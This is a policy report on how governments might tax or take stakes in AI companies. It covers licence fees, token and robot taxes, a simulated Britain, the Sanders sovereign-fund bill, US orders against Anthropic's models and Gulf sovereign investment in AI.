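Some of the pressure comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. China's leading developers give away their strongest models this way, according to Wossnig, and Chinese models led the download charts by early 2026. A developer that charges far more than its model costs to run has to offer something these free models cannot.

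Free models have not stopped leading AI companies from growing. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. But a government that took two years to design a tax on one model's profits would probably find little profit left to tax.

### What AI companies pay now

No state yet lives on AI revenue. The United States is arguably the closest, but it is still far from doing so. Nvidia's published figures imply a tax charge of somewhat more than $10 billion for the October quarter, if its operating expenses were close to the $11 billion it forecast for the next quarter. This estimate is rough because of gains and losses on investments, and some of the tax may go to other countries. Four such quarters would bring in about 1% of federal revenue, which is more than $5 trillion a year. If the government also took all of Nvidia's remaining profit, federal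 revenue would rise by only about 5%.

South Korea and Taiwan have smaller economies and very large chipmakers, so AI could become important to their budgets sooner. Both still collect large taxes on wages and spending.

Developers that make losses owe little or no corporate tax. Anthropic's operating loss suggests that it owed little for the first half of 2026. Its employees, who numbered 5,300 by September, pay income tax on their salaries and shares, so for now the treasury may collect more from them than from the company.

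Profitable companies can put off tax by investing. Since 2025, American law has let them deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips in the year they start to use it, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. They can also deduct interest on loans, within limits. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, point out that this combination can turn the tax on an investment into a subsidy.

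Suppose a company borrows 100 million dollars at 10% to buy chips that earn 110 million over the next year and are then worthless. Before tax, the company breaks even. If it has other profits, deducting the full price of the chips at once cuts this year's tax by 21 million, at the American rate of 21%. Next year it deducts 10 million of interest from the 110 million the chips earned and pays 21 million in tax on the remaining 100 million. In effect, the government has lent it 21 million for a year without interest, which makes the investment slightly profitable. A company that invests more every year can keep postponing its tax.

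Norway gives oil companies much the same immediate deduction for investment and still collects most of their profit, so the deduction is not a mistake in itself. But the American tax, with its 21% rate and interest deduction, leaves owners most of the rent and subsidises some of their borrowing.

### The licence fee

AI companies can sell to customers in countries where they have few staff and little property. Suppose one sells 100 million pounds of services in Britain through a local subsidiary. The subsidiary spends 20 million on British staff and offices and pays its foreign parent a 70 million licence fee to sell the parent's models. A 25% corporate tax on the remaining 10 million of profit would raise 2.5 million. A 5% levy on sales would raise 5 million, and a 10% withholding tax, charged on the fee as it leaves the country, would raise 7 million.

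The 70 million fee arrives as income in the parent's country. If the parent spends 30 million there on computing and research, it has a profit of 40 million, and a 25% tax brings that country 10 million, four times what Britain gets from corporate tax. But if the parent spends the whole 70 million on its next model and may deduct it at once, its country collects nothing that year. If the fee went to a tax haven instead, as Carvalho warned, neither country would collect much.

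Tax treaties limit Britain's power to impose the withholding tax. The treaty with the United States sets the rate on most licence fees at zero, and Wossnig notes that other treaties commonly cap it somewhere between a few per cent and the mid-teens.

The levy on sales is easier to collect, since a company can't move its customers abroad as it can its patents. Britain has charged 2% on the British revenue of search engines, social media and online marketplaces since 2020. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models. On Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, that would have been $489 million, even though the company made an operating loss in that period. A levy on sales therefore also falls on companies that have no rent to tax, and a high rate could drive out a small developer while having little effect on a large one.

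Companies can also pass the levy on to their customers. After Britain introduced its digital tax, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers and Google did the same for advertisers. The country's own residents then pay the tax, while the foreign owner keeps the rent.

### Taxes on tokens, machines and spending

Developers usually charge business customers by the number of tokens that a model reads and writes. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. *Position* proposes taxing developers a percentage of what they bill. The company that runs the data centre would check the token count and report the tax, and the money would go to the country where the customer uses the model.

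Wossnig describes several objections by the writer Dave Friedman to taxing tokens. Developers decide how their software divides text into tokens, so they could reduce the number of tokens without changing the service. The price of a token has also been falling by a factor of about 200 a year. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens would be 10% of the price when a million tokens cost a dollar, but 20 times the price a year later, when they cost half a cent.

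*Position* avoids these two problems by charging a percentage of the bill, which makes its token tax an ordinary sales tax on AI. But it exempts AI that businesses use to produce something else, which is a bigger problem. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers who each paid more than 100,000 dollars a year, and most of those sales would probably be exempt. A value-added tax works better because it still taxes what the AI contributed. An accountant who uses AI reclaims the tax on the AI bill but charges a household tax on the whole fee. If the only tax were a token tax with a business exemption, the AI's contribution would go untaxed.

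Other proposals target machines, which are easier to find than patents. A robot tax may be an annual charge on each robot or a share of the income robots earn. Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing machines that businesses use in production, at least while people still consume most of what the economy produces, because such taxes discourage investment. Data centres are also easy to tax. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use. A finished data centre can't leave Virginia, but its owner can build the next one elsewhere, just as Vernon's oil companies could go elsewhere before they had drilled.

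Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxes on spending once AI has taken over much of the work. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Anthropic had no input into the paper.) In their model, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of national output, is

L / (1 + εL)

where L is the share of output that goes to workers and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when the tax rises. If workers receive 60% of output and ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output. If their share falls to 10%, it is less than 10%.

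A tax on spending also reaches the owners of AI. With a 25% tax on purchases, somebody with 125 dollars can buy goods worth 100. A 20% tax on wages and existing wealth would have the same effect. Owners pay when they spend money, whatever its source, and the tax does not penalize saving. But such taxes tend to be regressive, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes, because poorer households spend a larger share of their income. To offset this, the government can return some of the revenue to everyone in equal amounts.

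Taxes on spending would raise little if the owners reinvested nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing AI capital directly in that case, and compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose AI capital worth 1,000 grows to 1,200 in a year. A 4% tax takes 48 for people to live on and leaves 1,152 to grow further. A 20% tax takes 240 but leaves only 960, so the same tax raises less the next year. In their simplest version, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. Under another plausible assumption about how people value future consumption, it is about 11%.

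The calculation gives the rate a government should choose if it could choose freely. At that stage, a few owners or AI systems would hold nearly all the capital in the economy, and in the model they can't refuse to pay.

### A simulated Britain

Wossnig built a simulation to test which taxes would reach AI profits in a highly automated economy. It follows 2,000 households for 600 periods while robots take over routine work and AI takes over office work. Households earn different returns on their savings, so some become much richer than others. In the British version, a foreign company owns the AI models and charges a markup equal to 25% of the value that AI and office workers produce together. The markup comes to about 13% of national output and leaves the country as a tax-deductible licence fee. Wossnig ran the simulation five times under each tax and compared the averages after automation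 was largely complete.

| Policy in the simulated Britain | Tax revenue from companies and their owners, % of output | Foreign share of the capital stock |
|---|---|---|
| No new tax | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

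Corporate tax raises almost nothing in any of these cases, because the licence fee is deductible and competition removes the profit on machines. The foreign share of the capital stock is so high because the AI company uses its fees to buy British assets. If it took all its fees home as goods instead, the foreign share would fall to zero, but British output would be roughly 30% lower because investment would be lower.

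The taxes look less effective in other runs. When the company can book its fees in a low-tax country, revenue from a combination of taxes falls from 7.6% to 5.3% of output. When the company responds to taxes by offering less AI, output falls by about a fifth, although the treasury's share of it hardly changes. If competition from open-weight models eliminates the rent, the foreign company stops buying up the country's assets, but the treasury has almost nothing to tax.

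Wossnig's American version changes only who owns the models. The rent then stays in the country as income for American shareholders, whom the government can tax. The main effect is more inequality, with the richest tenth of households holding about 47% of wealth, compared with 44% in the British version.

The 13% is an assumption based on research into how far large companies' prices exceed their costs, and it is very large by present standards. In today's Britain it would be roughly 400 billion pounds a year, while Anthropic's worldwide revenue in the first half of 2026 was 16.3 billion dollars. The simulation also assumes that the lasting rent comes from the models and that competition removes the profit on hardware, but in the accounts for 2026 the chipmaker has the profit. If that continued, a British levy on AI sales would fall on companies that pass much of their revenue on to Nvidia.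 The ranking of the taxes is more reliable than the amounts because it follows mostly from accounting. For example, a deductible fee escapes a tax on local profit whether it is 1% of output or 13%.

The simulation leaves out foreign governments. According to Wossnig, the United States opened tariff investigations into digital taxes in Britain, France and several other countries between 2019 and 2021, and threatened tariffs again in 2025. Canada has since repealed its digital tax, and India has dropped a similar one. American AI companies therefore have some of the protection that British and American oil companies had in the early 1950s, though it comes from tariffs rather than warships. A British finance minister who wanted a bigger share of their income would have to deal with officials in Washington as well as the companies.

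### Possible AI rentiers and their customers

The United States could become an AI rentier, since it has Nvidia, several of the leading developers and many of their shareholders. Licence fees from abroad would be external rent by Beblawi's definition. But AI profits would have to grow enormously. To raise half of today's federal revenue at a 21% tax rate, AI companies would need taxable profits of about $12 trillion a year, more than a third of current American output. At a rate like Norway's 78%, a little over $3 trillion would be enough. How soon the government could live on AI income therefore depends partly on whether it can overcome the owners' resistance to a higher rate, or take shares in the companies instead.

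Taiwan and South Korea could reach that point with much smaller profits, as long as chips remain scarce. China also has strong developers, but those that give away their best models collect no licence fees on them.

Britain, India and most other countries would be customers for AI. They could tax what their residents spend on it and perhaps a little of the rent, but they would not become rentier states, because their revenue would still depend on what their own people could afford to buy. Officials there would therefore have a financial reason to worry if wages collapsed.

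Ireland is harder to classify. It hosts few leading AI developers, but Wossnig notes that European customers of a company such as OpenAI may sign their contracts with an Irish subsidiary. Corporate tax already supplies more than a quarter of Ireland's tax revenue, and a few American technology and drug companies pay much of that corporate tax. If AI companies also booked large profits there, Irish officials could collect a lot of tax from an industry that employed few Irish people. But they would have trouble raising the rate, because the companies could move their profits to another country without moving any data centres.

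## The United States moves to own and command AI companies, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 the United States government agreed to buy a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. Less than a year later, a senator proposed that the government own half of every large AI company. By then, officials had barred one AI developer from military work and ordered it to withdraw its two best models. The government owned no shares in that developer, and the whole AI industry supplied only a small part of federal revenue.

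### Intel and Nvidia

On 7 August 2025 President Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over Tan's investments in Chinese companies. Two weeks later Intel had agreed to issue 433 million new shares to the government at $20.47 each, and Tan still had his job. The government paid with $8.9 billion in subsidies it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. Intel's shares were trading at almost $25, so the government immediately had a paper profit of nearly $2 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders.

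The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In Hart's terms, it bought a claim on income with hardly any residual control. It also received the right to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business, which makes that business more expensive to sell. But Trump had threatened Tan's job before the government owned any shares.

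In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 chips sold in China, in return for export licences. In December Trump offered to allow sales of the more powerful H200 there for a 25% share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the administration imposed the 25% charge as an import tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad.

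Payments by Chinese customers would be external rent by Beblawi's definition. American officials could make Nvidia share that money, but the H20 deal brought in very little at first because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

### Offers from the developers

Some developers themselves proposed public ownership. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", as quoted in the U.S. Senate bill. News reports also described an offer of 5% of OpenAI's shares to the government. Anthropic had included a sovereign wealth fund in its policy proposals, partly to "shape the sector's behavior". Shaping behavior would require some control over the companies, which a fund that only distributed money would not need.

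Trump took up the idea in June. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that he had reportedly discussed government stakes with the industry but that no details were public by July.

A small gift of shares could be a good deal for a company's owners. Raising the corporate tax rate from 21% to 30% would cut profits after tax by about 11%. Giving away 5% of the company would cost the owners less than half as much, so they would gain if the gift persuaded officials not to raise the tax rate. Officials would also have a reason to protect the value of the shares.

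### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, S. 4825, on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robots or the largest models. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have to pay.

Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury half of all its shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but someone who had owned 20% of the company would own 10%. In each class of shares, the Treasury would receive as many as already existed. A founder whose special shares carried 60% of the votes would be left with 30%, and the Treasury would hold 50%.

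*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the bill's tax as one-time, as does the Congressional Research Service. But under the bill's text, a company that later issued more shares, even to pay its staff, would have to give the Treasury an equal number. This could make new investment much less attractive.

Suppose a company is worth 100 billion dollars after the first transfer, so the Treasury and the private owners each hold shares worth 50 billion. The company sells new shares to raise 10 billion for a data centre, and must give the Treasury the same number of new shares for free. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is now worth 110 billion. The Treasury has 55 billion, the new investors have 10 billion, and the original private owners have 45 billion, down from 50 billion. The original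 owners would break even only if the data centre were worth 20 billion, twice what it cost.

Norway avoids this problem by paying the same percentage of a project's costs as it takes of the profits. Under the Sanders bill, an AI company could avoid it by borrowing or by reinvesting its profits, because neither requires issuing new shares. Young companies with small profits and poor credit would struggle to do either.

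A company could not easily escape by moving its legal home abroad. It would generally still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of the stock and it did not do substantial business in its new home country. A company that gave the Treasury too few shares would owe 60% instead of 50%. Companies such as Google, which earn most of their money from other businesses, would have 90 days to separate out their AI operations.

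### The commission and its votes

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, housed in the Treasury Department, would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists written by the Senate majority leader and three from lists written by the Speaker of the House. A party that controlled both houses would therefore write all the lists, though Sanders's office describes them as bipartisan. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

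Commissioners would serve for five years and could not own shares in the companies. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has repeatedly sided with presidents who wanted to remove officials with similar safeguards.

The commission would cast all the fund's votes and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. The fund's half of the votes is just short of a majority, but some private shareholders usually don't vote. If those who voted held 40% of the shares, the commission would have 50 votes out of every 90, or 56%. It could then fill the board with its own candidates, and the board could replace the chief executive.

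These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency. Nobody could sue them for putting those aims ahead of profit. As a shareholder in Intel, the government has no such power. But the power would belong to seven commissioners, and neither the president nor Congress could simply give them orders. The engineers could still resign, and using shares to keep them would be more expensive because the company would have to give the Treasury a share for every one it gave them.

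### The 5% payment

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on payments to citizens and services such as health care. Sanders's office estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so 5% would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 a person. As with Alaska's dividend, legislators would have to approve the money every year.

The companies might not pay out enough cash to cover this. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividends on their half, so the companies would have to pay out 700 billion dollars for the fund to get 350 billion. Nvidia made 65 billion in its October quarter. If it earned that much every quarter for a year and paid out all of it, the fund would get about 130 billion.

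Even the full $350 billion would be less than 7% of current federal revenue. Under the bill, officials would gain great power over AI companies long before they could live on AI income.

### Arguments over the bill

Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the proceeds and be able to slow the technology down. A tax on existing shares can't discourage investments that companies have already made, but like any seizure of quasi-rent, it could discourage future ones.

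Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and payments to citizens would shrink. Voters and officials might then resist safety rules that threatened share prices. Alaskans had a similar reason to worry about driving away oil companies.

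The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Agriculture Department could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without compensation. A demand for half a company's shares looks similar. Opponents could also argue that the transfer is a direct tax on property, which Congress would have to divide among the states by population. Supporters could reply that Congress has broad power to tax business activity, and that shareholders would keep every share they already had.

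### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Commerce Department officials compelled Anthropic by order, which worked much faster than any tax or share transfer could have. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

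The order relied on export controls, which can count giving a foreigner access to technology inside the United States as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. It said the evidence was a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Although it obeyed the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

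On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions a few days later. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. He also said officials had made sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

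Customers regained access to both models by 1 July, 19 days after the order. Leading developers now replace their best models every few months. If a model is its developer's best for six months, a 19-day ban takes up about a tenth of that time. Anthropic was losing sales every day, while the ban did little immediate harm to the federal budget, so even a company with a good legal case might have preferred to settle quickly.

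### Early access to new models

Ten days before the withdrawal order, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

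Just Security argued that the administration could not impose compulsory licences without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly stop it if it tried. Officials could still influence a release without announcing a licence. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It said it did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). In early July officials approved a broad release.

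The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is close to the Democrats, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the right. OpenAI's behaviour supports this conclusion, although the company may also have wanted good relations with an important customer. The Center concedes that action against Mythos may have been justified and that another administration might have done the same.

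The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments. Because the framework is secret, a president could delay one company's model and approve its rival's without outsiders knowing whether the two had met the same standard.

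### The Pentagon and two courts

The Pentagon had been in a separate dispute with Anthropic since the winter. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

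When the talks failed, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

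Hart's theory of control helps explain the dispute. The Pentagon was paying for a service, but Anthropic still decided what its models would refuse to do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the designation by arguing that a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" creates uncertainty for commanders who depend on it. Anthropic's restrictions would have been useless without that control.

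The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic, and the judge called the government's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other statute. The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

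The rulings conflict less than they seem to because they apply different statutes. 杨 explains in *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫* that the statute in the California case concerns adversaries who might deliberately sabotage or infiltrate government systems, while the one in the Washington case defines risk more broadly and requires no bad motive. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the court's judges had suggested at a hearing in May that unpredictable models and a lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the label.

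Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### Power without revenue

In both disputes, officials overruled a developer without depending on its income. They used their powers over exports and government purchasing, which they would have even if AI companies paid no tax. Rentier theory, which is about revenue, doesn't explain this kind of power.

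Dependence on AI revenue might even have made officials more cautious. Suppose AI companies supplied half of a $5 trillion federal budget, and one company paid a third of that. An order stopping all that company's business for 19 days would cost the Treasury about $43 billion. The actual cost to the budget in June 2026 was too small to matter.

But officials were much better at stopping Anthropic than at making it do what they wanted. The Pentagon could stop using Claude, but it did not get Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic partly because it had another supplier. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal would have been far more serious if no other company had been able to do the work.

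Anthropic could also do without the Pentagon contract, whose total value was little more than 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. The ban on dealing with defence contractors threatened much more of its business, so the courts mattered more to Anthropic than the contract did.

The courts restrained officials only partly and slowly. The California ruling came almost six months after the designation, a long time in an industry where a newer model can replace the best one within months. Officials also disagreed. In September the commerce secretary said Anthropic had settled its differences with the government, while the Pentagon kept its designation in place, according to 杨.

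### The midterm elections

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the rules. Much of their political spending went through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. Anthropic supported Public First, a rival network that favours regulation.

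Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by the news site The Intercept of the two networks' spending in the primaries. They spent 50.7 million dollars, including 21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a candidate who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. Bores lost, but the 21.3 million includes money from both sides, so it doesn't show how much the opposition to him achieved.

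Leading the Future then became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only 7.4 million dollars on the general election and had 34 million left. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes the change to a backlash in both parties.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November, as did the candidate they bet on most heavily in the general election. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans did badly across the country, so many of these candidates might have lost anyway. A fair test of the super PACs' effect would compare them with Republicans in similar districts who received no AI money.

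Democrats clearly thought that attacking the industry would help them. Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about AI or the power of technology companies in *The AI Election* (2026), compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The count reflects what candidates expected to work, not what did. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape some key races. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though it agreed that the industry's groups had done poorly.

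The owners had done better in Congress the year before, when, as the Tech Oversight Project points out, the 2025 budget gave technology companies research tax breaks they had sought for years. Lobbying over a tax deduction attracts less attention than an election campaign, and legislators who want data centres in their states have their own reasons to support one.

Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027. S. 4825 lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of each house. If it became law while Democrats held both houses, their leaders would write the lists of commissioners, but Trump would still make the appointments. The new majority can hold hearings on the model withdrawals or subpoena the unpublished framework without his signature.

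## Gulf governments buy into AI with oil money

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that by 19 November MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its stake. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also Abu Dhabi's deputy ruler and a brother of the UAE's president. Congress had not yet voted on whether the American government should take shares in AI companies, but officials in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh had already used oil money to buy billions of dollars' worth.

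### Who owns Humain, G42 and MGX

Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's largest sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025 to build data centres, develop Arabic models and invest abroad. According to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026), Aramco has since acquired 49% of the company for about $2.6 billion in cash and some of its own AI assets, and the PIF has kept 51%. The two owners are unlikely to fight for control, because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the PIF and the fund's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, chairs Aramco.

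In Abu Dhabi, Tahnoon founded G42 in 2018 to develop models and applications and to build data centres. When AI became too expensive for G42 alone, the company set up MGX with Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) calls G42 a private company, while *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Phenomenal World, 2026) describes it as mostly state-owned. The difference hardly affects who is in charge, because Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX. As in other Gulf industries, the ruling family includes both the leading officials and the leading capital owners.

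MGX also invests other people's money. In mid-2026 it closed a $49 billion fund. According to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, the investors include foreign pension funds and other sovereign wealth funds. Abu Dhabi had never raised so much from outsiders. The money lets MGX make bigger deals, but it also gives Tahnoon less freedom to use the fund for politics. If he favoured one developer for diplomatic reasons and lost money, he would have to explain the loss to the pension funds.

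### Large stakes with few votes

MGX has invested in three rival American developers. According to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), it joined a $20 billion funding round at Elon Musk's xAI in January 2026, co-led a $30 billion round at Anthropic in February and a $122 billion round at OpenAI in March, and joined another Anthropic round in May. These amounts are totals from all investors, and Gulf funds seldom publish their own share.

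MGX has almost no control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the seven co-founders a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and lets an independent trust elect a majority of the board. The other 49.9% of the votes belong to the ordinary voting shares, including those MGX bought when the company went public. According to the filing, holders of these shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

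MGX's stake is also small. At the 19 November price, the whole company was worth roughly $1.6 trillion, so even a $30 billion stake would be less than 2%. MGX's votes might matter if the founders disagreed, because when a majority of them cannot agree, their special share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The special share also disappears if fewer than three founders remain.

Humain has no more say over xAI. It paid $3 billion for about 1.2% of the company in January 2026, and its holding became SpaceX shares when Musk's SpaceX took over xAI the next month. Humain calls itself a "significant minority shareholder", but Musk controls more than 82% of SpaceX's votes, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). At OpenAI, a 2025 reorganisation gave a nonprofit foundation the right to appoint the directors.

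MGX has more power in companies that don't develop leading models. It owns 15% of TikTok's American business, where one of its executives sits on the seven-member board. MGX and its partners also bought all of Aligned Data Centers, one of the largest American data center operators, in a deal worth $40 billion. In Hart's terms, the partners have residual control of Aligned. Within American law, they can decide where it builds and who it rents space to, but the tenants decide what their models do.

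Investors can also have influence without votes when a company is short of money. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had objected on ethical grounds to working on AI with undemocratic countries, but in a memo quoted by Alexander, he told staff that without the Middle East's money it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Anthropic then accepted investments from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and MGX. The Gulf's leverage has probably shrunk since then. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, more than eight times the size of MGX's fund, so a developer that lost MGX's support could probably find the money elsewhere. That might change if other investors became less enthusiastic about AI.

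### American chips, operators and models

Gulf governments have more control over data centres on their own land, but have built only a small part of what they plan. Saudi Arabia's Humain wants 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that in September 2026 it was building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea. The next month it announced up to 84 megawatts more, or about 27,000 Nvidia chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that more than half of that is for an unnamed American customer. Abu Dhabi plans a 5-gigawatt campus that would include Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt site for OpenAI and its partners.

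Nvidia needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to send its advanced chips to these sites. The department first approved Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, on strict security and reporting conditions. Alexander adds that the two governments' agreements with Washington require American companies to operate the data centres that use the chips. A Gulf state can therefore own the land, the building and the chips but not be free to choose who runs the data centre.

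American officials have already used the Gulf's need for chips to change what G42 does. Phenomenal World describes secret talks with the Biden administration that led G42 to sell its stakes in Chinese technology companies and remove Huawei's chips from its data centres. Microsoft then signed a $1.5 billion deal in the Emirates. (G42 gave up less than it seemed to, because its shares in TikTok's Chinese owner went to another of Tahnoon's investment firms.)

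This reverses Vernon's obsolescing bargain, because the host government sinks the money and foreign suppliers sell it something it must keep buying. Humain's latest order includes a newer generation of chips for 2027. Each new generation gives American officials another chance to change the terms.

The best models in Gulf data centres are also foreign. Humain has an Arabic model and G42 has one for Hindi, but both companies rely on American developers for the most capable systems. The Commerce Department's June 2026 ban on foreigners using Anthropic's best models applied to the company's Emirati shareholders too. Open-weight models are safer for the Gulf because Humain can keep running a downloaded copy even if the developer or the American government objects.

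Gulf officials have some ways to push back. *If Compute is the New Oil*, an article from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that China offers weaker chips with fewer restrictions, as well as strong open models. Gulf investors may also have influenced American officials through business deals. In January 2025 a company linked to G42 bought a $500 million stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm that President Trump's family mostly owned. MGX later used the firm's digital currency for a $2 billion transaction. The American and Emirati governments deny that these deals affected the chip licences. If they did, the Emirates got its way by enriching the president's family, because it could not make Nvidia or the Commerce Department supply the chips.

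### Data centres in the 2026 war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck all six Gulf monarchies within hours. The next day an Iranian drone hit an Amazon data centre in Dubai. Alexander calls this the first military attack on a large cloud provider. Nearby strikes disrupted a second site in Dubai and one in Bahrain. The attacks damaged or disrupted two of Amazon's three groups of data centres in the Emirates, and major banks and payment services went down.

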